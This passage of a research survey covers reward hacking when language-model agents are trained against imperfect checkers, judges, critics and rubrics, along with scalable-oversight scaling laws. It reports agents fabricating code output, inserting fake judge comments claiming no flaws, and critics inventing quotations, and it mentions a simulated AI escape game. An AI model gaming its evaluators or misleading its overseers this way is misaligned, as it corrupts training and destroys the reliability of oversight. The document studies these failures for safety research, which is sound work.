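When an evaluator accepts wrong answers, the agent can earn a high score without being right. When the checker accepted approximate answers, its false-positive rate approached 100% by about step 50 of training. Almost every answer then earned the same score, so the agent had little to learn from and its accuracy stopped rising. With the "python" checker, accuracy fell to almost zero.

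J does not predict this collapse because it averages over all wrong answers, whereas the agent moved towards the particular ones that the "python" checker accepted. The checker never rejected a correct answer, so its J was 1 minus its false-positive rate and could never be negative. If its errors had been random, a non-negative J would have meant that the agent would learn or, at worst, drift aimlessly.

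### Why one trigger is worse than another

The agents put "Certainly" at the start of mostly correct solutions, but with "python" they changed the solutions themselves. They began to imitate computer code and then made up its output. One such answer gave −33.05 for a sum whose correct answer is 79.637.

A simplified calculation shows why the second habit, imitating code, is so destructive. Suppose an agent is right 20% of the time when it reasons in words and never when it imitates code. The faulty checker gives solutions in words an average score of 0.2 and solutions in code a score of 1. Training therefore shifts the agent towards code, and it loses the reasoning that produced its correct answers. By contrast, the agent can put a word like "Certainly" in front of any solution and keep its reasoning, although correct answers no longer score higher than wrong ones.

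Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the conditional advantage of a trigger, which is the average advantage that a perfect evaluator would have given to the answers containing the trigger. Suppose half of an agent's answers are correct, so that correct answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. If three of four answers with the trigger are correct, its conditional advantage is (3 − 1)/4 = +0.5. If only one is correct, the conditional advantage is −0.5.

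The other important quantity is how often the trigger appears before training. To study both, the researchers chose 51 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's samples and trained a separate agent with each phrase as the trigger. Four of the runs illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
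| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

Phrases that tended to accompany correct answers led to a plateau, whether common or rare, because the agent learned them along with correct reasoning. Phrases that tended to accompany wrong answers caused a collapse if common but did little harm if rare. The agent trained with "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

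The checker compared four answers at a time, which helps explain why the trigger phrase's rarity protects the agent. If the phrase appears in 5.9% of answers, about 78% of groups lack it, and the checker scores those groups without error. If it appears in 12.8%, only about 58% of groups lack it. When the trigger is rare, the agent may therefore learn to solve the problems before it learns the shortcut.

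*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the same competition with a simple identity. If q is the share of accepted outputs that are exploits, then

share of correct outputs = share of accepted outputs × (1 − q).

If acceptance doubles from 40% to 80% while q rises from 0.5 to above 0.75, the share of correct outputs still falls. In an experiment with a neural network, correctness fell while acceptance rose when q started at 0.5. When q started at 0.1, both rose throughout the experiment.

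Agents differ in how often they initially produce the output that an evaluator misjudges, so the same evaluator can ruin one agent and leave another unharmed. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been trained to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during the run, so the checker that had ruined the other two agents made no mistakes on this one.

An evaluator with a lower initial error rate can even produce a worse agent. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that accepted approximate answers and made it accept only those on one side of the correct value. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the agents did worse, especially OLMo. This is probably because an agent still aims at the correct value when errors on both sides are accepted, but learns to aim too high or too low when only one side is.

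Making the exploit less reliable helped a great deal. When the checker accepted "python" answers only 80% of the time, training was much slower but no longer ended in complete collapse. At 50%, the agents stopped exploiting the error and learned almost normally. A correct answer always earned a full point, while the exploit earned half a point on average, so agents that could do the sums scored higher by doing them.

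The researchers also tried replacing the faulty checker with the perfect one on some steps. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to rescue most of the stalled runs, but they needed it on every second step to prevent the collapse. In most cases the agents kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct answers.

These results held for three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model. But the task was simple, and the researchers chose the errors themselves. Real evaluators may make several kinds of systematic error at once.

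### Optimistic evaluators

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) tested more realistic mistakes. An access-control program allowed or blocked an action according to ten features, such as the tool, the target and the user's login level. The agent read the program's decision and had to explain which features had led to it. A computer can try every combination of features, so the researchers could score exactly how good each explanation was, with a maximum of 1. They trained a 4-billion-parameter agent for 150 steps with the exact score and with seven kinds of faulty evaluator.

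The agent started with a real quality of 0.731, and training with the exact score raised it to an average of 0.871. One faulty evaluator checked whether the listed features were sufficient to explain the decision but did not penalize irrelevant ones. Trained with this evaluator, the agent learned to list almost every feature, for instance eight when three were enough. The evaluator scored the final agent at 0.940, but the agent's real quality had dropped to 0.667.

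Another evaluator checked only whether the agent had stated the right decision, which it nearly always had. So all scores were the same on 137 of the 150 steps, and the agent learned almost nothing. An evaluator that used an outdated copy of the access rules did no measurable harm. It scored the explanations much too low, but still ranked them mostly correctly.

Random errors did more harm here than in the arithmetic experiments. When the evaluator had a 15% chance of misreading each feature, it misread at least one of the ten about 80% of the time. The agent ended at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another, both worse than at the start. Random errors can evidently make an agent worse, not just slow its training, at least in short runs.

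To explain the damage, the researchers measured how often each evaluator preferred the worse of two explanations (s). Measuring this doesn't require training an agent, but the values they used for these runs came from a test they did afterwards. They also measured the share of training steps on which the evaluator's scores differed within a group (u), which a short trial run can estimate. The damage was roughly

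loss of real quality ≈ β × s × u,

where β was 1.81 for evaluators that overrate explanations and 0.77 for those that underrate them. If s is 0.2 and u is 0.5, the predicted loss is 0.18 for an optimistic evaluator and 0.08 for a pessimistic one. A pessimistic evaluator wastes some good explanations, whereas an optimistic one gives the agent something bad to aim for.

The formula should not be taken as a law, because both values of β were much smaller in a second implementation. Overrating was again more harmful than underrating, but the evaluator that ignored irrelevant features reduced real quality by only 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. The researchers could not explain the difference. They found that a better starting agent could be more vulnerable. When they gave Phi-3.5-mini more initial training, the drop in quality grew from 0.017, too small to distinguish from zero,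 to 0.087.

Agents also find exploits that nobody planted. Gupta and Joshi report that 5 of 10 mathematics runs with a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly because the agent learned to submit empty answers. With another judge, 94% of the agent's outputs became the same stock phrase.

### Comparing weaker and stronger evaluators

The classic picture of this process comes from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimized outputs against a small model, its own score kept rising, while the score from the large model rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, real quality followed the curve

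quality gain = d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting agent, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve peaks at d = α/(2β), after which further optimization makes the outputs worse.

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* contains a modern example of the same rise and fall. The agent, Qwen3-8B, wrote short Python programs, and a judge predicted whether each program would pass its unit tests. Running the tests then gave the real score.

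| Evaluator | Best score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent, for comparison | 0.487 | 0.487 |
| 4-billion-parameter judge | 0.704 | 0.652 |
| 30-billion-parameter judge | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Real unit tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |

The agent trained with the weaker judge still improved a lot, although some of this gain may come from learning to finish and format its answers. Both judges recognized over 90% of passing outcomes, but a smaller share of the weaker judge's approvals were correct. The study trained only one agent with each judge, so it can't show which property of the judges caused the difference in results.

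Accuracy thresholds from other studies are roughly consistent. Yan and colleagues' judges made an agent worse when they were at most 81% accurate. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), evaluators checked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. An agent trained with GPT-4o-mini, which agreed with a panel of reference judges 76% to 82% of the time, peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps. With GPT-OSS-120B, which agreed 92% of the time, the agent reached 0.316 and was still improving at the end of the run. These results don't establish a general threshold between 82% and 92%, because the planted errors show that an evaluator can be right almost all the time at first and still make an agent much worse.

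*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to operate smartphone apps. The evaluators were the benchmark's built-in checker and a single judging method run with three different language models. The first three columns compare the evaluators with human labels.

| Evaluator | Accuracy | Successes recognized | Approvals that were correct | Agent's best success rate |
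|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in checker | 94.6% | 87.2% | 98.6% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 93.6% | 86.9% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 75.6% | 93.7% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 93.6% | 80.2% | 39.9% |

More accurate evaluators trained better agents here, but the built-in checker had an advantage because it also measured the final success rates. GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 approved fewer failures and trained a slightly better agent. The two agents tied on the full set of tasks at the end of training, so this comparison doesn't clearly support the finding that false positives do more damage than false negatives.

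Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, tried eight evaluators on one small agent, Qwen2.5-0.5B. The reward was the probability the evaluator assigned to the agent's answer, on the theory that a good model assigns high probability to good answers. Two language-model judges then compared the trained agent's answers with the untrained agent's.

An agent trained with a randomly initialized evaluator won 55.8% of these comparisons, which shows how much improvement can appear without useful feedback. All seven real evaluators did better, including the smallest, which had about half as many parameters as the agent. Their win rates were at least 59%, and one of the largest reached 70%. Larger evaluators generally gave better results, but not with every increase in size, and moving to a larger model within the Qwen family brought no further gain.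 The experiments were too short to rule out that the method could eventually make an agent sound like its evaluator instead of making it better.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that training is robust to erroneous rewards. It measures an evaluator by its agreement with a stronger one and doesn't examine which errors cause which results, so it doesn't show what happens when an agent finds an error it can exploit.

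### The capability gap or the evaluator's own level

In all these comparisons, a stronger evaluator was also further ahead of the agent, or less far behind it. The comparisons therefore can't show whether the evaluator's own ability matters or only its ability relative to the agent. If only relative ability matters, developers should expect an evaluator that works well today to stop working once the agent catches up.

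Kenton and colleagues, who studied debate as an aid to judges, favor the gap. They write that judge hacking "worsens precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy". Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a mathematical model in which the gap plays a central part. They describe oversight as a contest between an overseer and an attacker who tries to get something past it. Each has an Elo rating for the contest, as chess players do. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the attacker's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

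1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400)).

With equal ratings the overseer wins half the time, and an overseer 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one particular contest. Engels and colleagues relate them to a model's general capability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Below some level of general capability, a model can't play the game and its contest rating is flat. Above that level, the contest rating rises linearly with general capability, then levels off once the model plays as well as the game allows.

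The researchers had existing language models play four games. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In debate, a judge hears two opposing sides. In the backdoor game, the attacker hides a malicious function in a program and the overseer looks for it. The fourth game simulates an AI's escape from the company that built it.

A short calculation with their model shows that the gap is only part of the story. On the rising part of both curves, let the overseer's contest rating be a_G + m_G × g, where g is its general capability. If the attacker is ahead by Δ, its contest rating is a_H + m_H × (g + Δ). The difference between the ratings is then

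E_H − E_G = (a_H − a_G) + m_H × Δ + (m_H − m_G) × g.

If both ratings rise equally fast with general capability, the last term is zero and only the gap Δ matters. If greater capability doesn't help the attacker, m_H is zero and only the overseer's level matters.

The games include cases close to the second situation. In debates on one set of questions and in the escape simulation, more capable attackers did about as well as less capable ones, while more capable overseers did better. In Mafia, both sides improved with capability, and the villagers improved faster. In the backdoor game, attackers gained more than overseers, mainly because stronger models were better at writing backdoors that worked, though these were no harder to spot.

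Engels and colleagues also consider a chain of overseers, in which each trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer. Even with the best number of steps, they estimate that oversight across a gap of 400 general Elo points would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and only 9.4% to 13.5% in the other three games. The games were between already trained models told to win. No agent learned from its overseer's mistakes, so the relevance of these estimates to training has to be inferred.

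Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested the question in training by combining different agents with different judges. The agents were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and they learned to solve GSM8K problems. The judges saw no reference answers. Wang measured the damage with the fooled fraction,

(current false-positive rate − initial rate) / (1 − initial rate),

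which is 0 if the judge is as reliable on wrong answers as it was at the start and 1 if it now accepts all of them. The table shows eight of the 12 pairings, with the fooled fraction for steps 101 to 150.

| Judge | Agent | Judge's initial AUC | Fooled fraction | Held-out accuracy, start and step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.975 | 0.33, 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.816 | 0.33, 0.25 |
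| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.374 | 0.33, 0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.673 | 0.33, 0.30 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.853 | 0.33, 0.21 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.965 | 0.61, 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.654 | 0.61, 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.414 | 0.61, 0.61 |

No pairing of agent and judge raised average held-out accuracy by more than 0.04 at any point, and weak judges made the agents much worse. The exploits were often fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. In one solution that the 7-billion-parameter judge accepted, every step was correct except the final sum, which gave 31 instead of 41.

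Accuracy on the training problems rose in 11 of the 12 pairings, which could be mistaken for learning. The agents sampled their answers at random during training, whereas the held-out test used their most likely output at each step. In the four pairings that Wang checked, the agents had mostly become more consistent at giving the answers they were already most likely to give. After 50 steps with the 3-billion-parameter judge, the larger agent's accuracy had risen by 0.23 with random sampling but by only 0.035 without it.

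Wang also trained both agents with the ground truth as the reward. The larger agent gained 0.054, so the judges were responsible for its lack of progress when they supplied the reward. The smaller agent gained 0.022, too little to distinguish from chance, so its failure to improve with the judges is only weak evidence that they were at fault.

The fooled fraction depended more clearly on the judge's AUC than on the capability gap, which Wang calculated from the judge's AUC and the agent's accuracy. Its rank correlation with the judge's AUC was −0.69, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.94 to −0.14. Its correlation with the gap was −0.30, and the interval included zero. In one comparison chosen in advance, the gap between the 3-billion-parameter judge and the small agent was larger than the gap between the 7-billion-parameter judge and the large agent, but the small agent reached a fooled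 fraction of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner.

This is evidence against the idea that the gap alone determines the pace, but 12 small pairings aren't conclusive. With only two agents, the gap is a transformed version of the judge's AUC minus one of two constants, so the two explanations make similar predictions. The confidence interval for the difference between their correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00. The pairings also share agents and judges, so they provide less information than 12 independent experiments would.

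AUC depends on whose answers the judge reads as well as on the judge's own level. All three Qwen2.5 judges had a lower AUC on the larger agent's answers than on the smaller one's, so AUC already reflects part of the gap in capability between judge and agent. AUC also doesn't fully explain how much an agent fools a judge. The Llama judge and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge had almost the same AUC on the smaller agent's answers, but that agent fooled the Qwen judge considerably more.

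The experiment doesn't show what happens when an agent clearly surpasses its judge, which is the most important case. In 11 pairings the judge was at least as large as the agent. The exception was Qwen3-0.6B, which judged the 1.5-billion-parameter agent but could solve the problems about as well as that agent. The agent took at least as long to fool this judge as to fool the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge. Testing that case would require agents with a much wider range of ability, including some that solve problems their judges can't.

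## Helping a weak evaluator with critiques, debate and rubrics

An evaluator that can't find an agent's mistakes alone might find them with help from a more capable model, and the most capable model available is often the agent itself. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed an early version of this idea, called recursive reward modeling. People first train an agent on tasks they can evaluate unaided. That agent helps them evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second agent helps them evaluate a third, and so on.

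One example from Leike and colleagues is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading every draft would take people too long, so assistants summarize the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these tasks is simpler than writing the novel, and people can train the assistants for them in the same way. The plan requires people to divide the evaluation into easier tasks without leaving anything out. Training may change any aspect of the novel that no assistant checks, in any direction. Leike and colleagues left open whether one assistant's mistakes would lead to larger mistakes in the next agent or training could reduce them.

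They also suggested that the assistant could be a copy of the agent, playing against it. Debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in the same year, is based on this idea. In a simple form of debate, one copy answers a question, another copy criticizes the answer, and a judge reads both and decides. Debate partly addresses the informed oversight problem because the critic searches for flaws for the judge and has roughly the same knowledge as the agent.

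Early attempts to train models for debate did not make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success. Its debaters argued about reading-comprehension questions with two possible answers and had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The paper therefore measured how well the judge chose between answers, not whether training improved the answers.

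### Training an agent against a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether a critic improves the agent. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen and had no answer key. On its own, the judge solved about two thirds of the problems. The agent started slightly below that level and quickly passed it, so the experiment covers an agent that is better at the task than its judge, a case largely missing from Wang's pairings.

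In the baseline, the judge read the agent's solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The agent's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favor. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which read the solution and wrote a short critique before the judge voted. The critic's reward was 1 − r, the share of votes against the solution. A third version replaced the judge with an answer key.

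On problems held out from training, accuracy peaked at 0.726 with the judge alone, 0.747 with the critic and 0.773 with the answer key. The critic therefore recovered about 45% of the difference in accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key.

The results after the peak matter more in practice, because developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so need a method that still works if they train for too long. With the judge alone, the agent's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the Matthews correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth declined steadily. With the critic, this correlation stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy remained close to its peak.

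The agent trained without a critic learned to write comments in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary critic. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions when training was 30% complete. In one problem, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a pile during the day, and a secretary types the top letter whenever there is time. Letter 8 is finished before lunch, and the task is to count the possible typing orders after lunch. The agent answered 128 because it assumed that the secretary always types letter 9 first after lunch. The correct answer is 704, because the secretary might type letter 9 later or might have finished it before lunch. The judge accepted the agent's solution, which included remarks that the critic could find no flaws and that the judge would follow the logic.

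During training, the judge's written assessments also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Kenton and colleagues suggest that exploits carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does, because the same weakness in a judge can affect its verdicts on many problems.

The two-point rise in peak accuracy is less certain than the reported statistics imply. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats several answers to the same problem as independent. To keep training stable, they also gave debate a quarter of the baseline's learning rate, and only half of each debate batch trained the agent's solutions. Smaller updates could delay reward hacking even without a critic. The baseline runs differed only in their random seeds, so they don't rule this out.

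### A weaker judge and a rebuttal

To find out how much ability the judge needs, the researchers turned off its hidden reasoning and limited its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems itself. Without a critic, the agent learned to exploit this weakened judge faster than the standard one. Adding a critic slowed the decline in the agent's accuracy, and letting the agent write a rebuttal slowed it further. With both, the agent was nearly as accurate as it had been with the standard judge and a critic. The rebuttal had not helped with the standard judge, whose verdicts were already stable.

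The weakened judge was less accurate from the start, but with the rebuttal its verdicts worsened at about the same rate as the standard judge's did with a critic alone. Kenton and colleagues therefore suggest that how quickly a judge's verdicts worsen may matter more than how accurate they are at the start, although a less accurate judge also slows learning.

Other ways of making the judge's task easier failed. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, the agent exploited the judge faster than in the baseline. When the agent had to write short numbered steps, its accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. In preliminary runs, using a critic that did not learn alongside the agent worked no better than using no critic. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic must train with the agent. This conclusion is tentative, since they also cite experiments by Gould and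 colleagues in which adding a critic helped but optimizing it added little.

### How the critic exploits the judge

Training rewards the critic for persuading the judge, so the critic can learn to exploit the judge's errors just as the agent can. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long arguments. An agent can't learn from a judge that rejects every solution, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton add in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about the paper, that the agent's accuracy collapsed.

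The researchers fixed this by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalizing any excess. The critic could still reason privately at any length. All three limits gave similar results, though at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated.

A short critique is sometimes enough to expose a flaw. In one debate, the agent claimed to have found the minimum of an expression. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that this minimum required an equation to have three positive roots, when it had only one real root. But some flaws take longer to explain, and the judge may miss them if critiques have a word limit.

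The critic was still dishonest under these limits. The researchers instructed it to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, and it complained about ambiguous wording when it had no better objection. With the weakened judge, it invented quotations from the agent's solution and put its claims in capital letters. The agent also learned during training to ignore an instruction to give wrong answers, and it reached about the same peak accuracy as before.

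Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a dishonest critic because developers use only the agent's first answer once training is over. They compare the critic to a lawyer who argues one side of a case as strongly as possible. This approach can work if the judge believes true objections more often than false ones.

In concurrent work that Kenton and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues also trained a model to debate mathematics solutions in front of a weaker judge. The agent's accuracy rose, but the judge's verdicts got worse because the critic learned to condemn correct solutions in harsh language. In a version with two critiques, the critic would first call a solution correct and then attack it in the final turn, when the agent could no longer reply.

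An agent can still improve under such a judge if J stays positive. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, it rejects most correct solutions, but J is still 0.20 − 0.05 = 0.15.

Kenton and colleagues think the two studies' results differ partly because the problems Wells and colleagues used were too easy. The model could already solve most of them, which Kenton and colleagues believe is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). The studies also used different models and judges, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference restrained the critic.

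### Rubrics written by the agent

A rubric helps the judge in another way, by listing what a good answer should contain. Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, trained one model, Qwen3-8B, both to answer questions and to write a rubric for each question. A frozen judge with 1.7 billion parameters scored the answers against the rubric. Training switched between the two roles every 50 steps. When the model answered questions, its reward was the judge's score. When it wrote rubrics, its reward was

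0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse answer) + 0.3 × format,

where format is 1 if the judge's software can read the rubric and 0 otherwise. A rubric therefore earned more if it helped the judge separate the two answers.

In the main version, the researchers assumed that the agent's current answer was better than one it had written 20 to 100 steps earlier. Nobody labeled which answer was better, so if the agent had become worse in the meantime, the rubric writer would have learned to prefer the worse answers.

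One question asks for the largest possible area of a rectangle with a perimeter of 48. Before training, Qwen3-8B wrote five criteria of equal weight, such as whether the answer "correctly calculates the maximum area". A judge would have to do the mathematics to apply them. The trained model put 80% of the weight on a single criterion, that the answer is 144, so the judge only has to look for that number.

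The new rubrics made the same judge more accurate. On RewardBench 2, which tests whether a judge can pick the best answer, the 1.7-billion-parameter judge scored 26.2% with rubrics from the untrained model and 46.0% with rubrics from the trained one. The researchers also repeated the whole training process with judges of different sizes. The last column shows the trained agent's average score on 12 benchmarks.

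| Judge's parameters | Judge's score on RewardBench 2 | Trained agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 22.1% | 67.9% |
| 1.7 billion | 46.0% | 69.3% |
| 4 billion | 61.6% | 66.5% |
| 8 billion | 59.5% | 67.1% |
| 14 billion | 67.6% | 69.0% |
| 32 billion | 66.5% | 67.7% |

Agents trained with small judges did about as well as those trained with large ones. An agent trained with the 1.7-billion-parameter judge on rubrics from GPT-4.1 scored 66.7%. An agent trained with the reward model Skywork scored 59.7%, although Skywork itself scored 86.4% on RewardBench 2.

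Li and colleagues conclude that the content of the rubric matters more than the ability of the judge. The result for the smallest judge is less clear support for this than it seems, because that judge did no better on RewardBench 2 than random guessing among four answers. Much of the agent's score may therefore not depend on accurate evaluation. A conference abstract of the same work, *Self-Evolving Language Models through Co-evolved Discriminative Rubrics*, reports 70.0% for an agent trained with a 0.6-billion-parameter judge and a simpler reward for rubrics. The agent's scores differ between the two versions of the experiment by about as much as they differ between judges in the table, so the order of the judges means little.

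In the rectangle example, the rubric writer has to know that the area is 144, and the rubric writer is the same model as the agent. A human expert who writes a reference answer adds knowledge that the agent may lack, but a rubric written by the agent can't. If the model believed the area was 140, its rubric could reward that answer and penalize the correct one. Li and colleagues tried using separate models for the two roles and got the same average score, but both models started as Qwen3-8B and probably shared many mistakes.

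Training a rubric writer for a weak judge also favors criteria that the judge can check. For a summary about artificial intelligence in software development, the trained writer's rubric gave 80% of the weight to formatting and keywords and 20% to content. Li and colleagues point out that a small judge can check formatting and keywords more reliably than quality. They acknowledge that a frozen judge limits how complex the criteria can become.

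### Telling sound criticism from false criticism

A critic can find a flaw for the judge, but the judge still has to recognize that the flaw is real. To see how much depends on this, suppose the critic objects to every solution and the judge rejects a solution whenever it believes the objection. The judge believes a share s of sound objections and a share u of false ones. The critic finds a real flaw in a share c of wrong solutions and makes a false objection to the rest. The judge then accepts correct solutions at the rate 1 − u and wrong ones at the rate 1 − cs − (1 − c)u. The difference is

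J = c × (s − u).

If c is 0.9, s is 0.8 and u is 0.3, then J is 0.45. A critic that found every real flaw would raise J only to 0.5. If the critic learned to make false objections as convincing as sound ones, J would drop to zero, however many real flaws the critic found.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) measured how real judges use critiques, without training any of the models. A stronger model solved programming or logic problems and defended its solution. A weaker judge then decided whether the solution was correct after reading either the defense alone or the defense and a response from a critic, which could agree or disagree. The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to correct and wrong solutions. It also shows how often a judge that reached the right verdict had checked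 the solution itself instead of summarizing what it had read.

| Agent and critic | Judge | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, without critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
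| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The critic helped in the first three pairings, though the gain for Qwen3.5-122B shrank to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. In these pairings, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct solutions, and the judge checked what the critic wrote. In the last two, the critic was at most slightly better than the judge, and the judge checked less often when it had a critique. Because these two differences occurred together, the five pairings can't show which one matters more.

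Where the critic helped, it mainly kept the judge from accepting wrong solutions, the more harmful error in training. The judge's false-positive rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while its false-negative rate hardly changed. Further rounds of argument made little difference, since the judge gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time without them. This result doesn't contradict the finding that rebuttals helped Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge, because a rebuttal may matter more once a critic has learned to mislead through training.

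People may use debates better than weak models do. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defend opposite statements about little-known scientific and technological developments. About half the human judges began with a mistaken view of the topic. Reading a debate raised the share who chose the true statement from 41% to 58%, which is only modestly better than guessing. A conversation with a single advocate did not help.

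Results for AI judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though this could be due to chance. Groups of AI judges did not reliably fix the problem. When copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate among themselves, those in a correct minority gave up their view more often than those in an incorrect minority.

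Debate also requires both sides to try to win. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that models that already have harmful goals could cooperate to fool the judge. They hope to avoid this by starting with models that don't collude and training them to compete.

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether a critic trained with the answer key on a fixed set of solutions can correct a frozen judge. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well on new problems when rewarded for doing so itself, but it learned only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the right verdict, which included defending correct solutions. The researchers suggest that the judge's verdicts may have been too noisy to learn from, or that the judge may have changed its first assessment too rarely.

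## Training the evaluator alongside the agent

A frozen evaluator can only apply what it learned before the agent began to change. In co-training, developers update the evaluator along with the agent, usually on the agent's latest outputs. Each update needs labels, and the source of those labels determines whether the evaluator still measures real quality.

### Why a frozen evaluator falls behind

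An evaluator usually learns from outputs collected before the agent's training begins. As the agent improves, it makes fewer of the mistakes found in those outputs, and a larger share of its remaining mistakes are kinds the evaluator never learned to recognize. If the evaluator accepts these as often as correct answers, its J falls to zero. Its reward variance may also fall, which slows learning.

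This concern dates back to early work on RLHF. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues reported that agents developed odd behavior when the reward predictor learned only from data collected at the start of training.

In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tracked a single agent's mistakes during training. The agent, Qwen3-4B, learned to shop on a website, do household tasks and run science experiments, all in simulation, and to answer questions by searching. The team gave versions of it from early, middle and late training the same held-out tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro then described the cause of each failure, and the team plotted the descriptions so that similar ones appeared close together.

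In t-SNE plots of the failures, those from shopping and search formed fairly compact clusters that moved during training. Failures in the household and science tasks were more scattered, and some kinds persisted throughout. The plots show that the mix of failures changed, but not by how much, because t-SNE distorts distances.

### How judges age

A change in the agent's mistakes matters only if the evaluator judges the new ones less accurately. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, measured this for judges trained to pick the correct answer from two. The answers came from an older, weaker group of models, which solved 17% to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42% to 50%.

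The researchers trained three models as judges, each in three ways. All nine judges trained on the older group's answers were 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points less accurate on the newer group's answers. Training on the newer answers instead raised accuracy on them by 0.3 to 7.6 points.

The drop seems to come mainly from a mismatch between the answers a judge learned from and the ones it had to judge. Judges trained on strong models' newer answers were more accurate on those answers than on the older ones in eight of nine cases, which suggests that the newer answers aren't simply harder to judge.

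Updating an existing judge worked nearly as well as training a new one. Of three judges trained on the older answers and then on the newer ones, two came within a point of judges trained only on the newer answers, and the third fell 3.3 points short. However, new answers to old questions were not enough, because judges were up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions absent from their training. A co-trained evaluator's accuracy on the training problems may therefore overstate its accuracy on others.

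Aging of this kind, which happened without any agent training against the judges, is mild compared with the damage in Wang's experiments, where agents did.

### Learning from known answers

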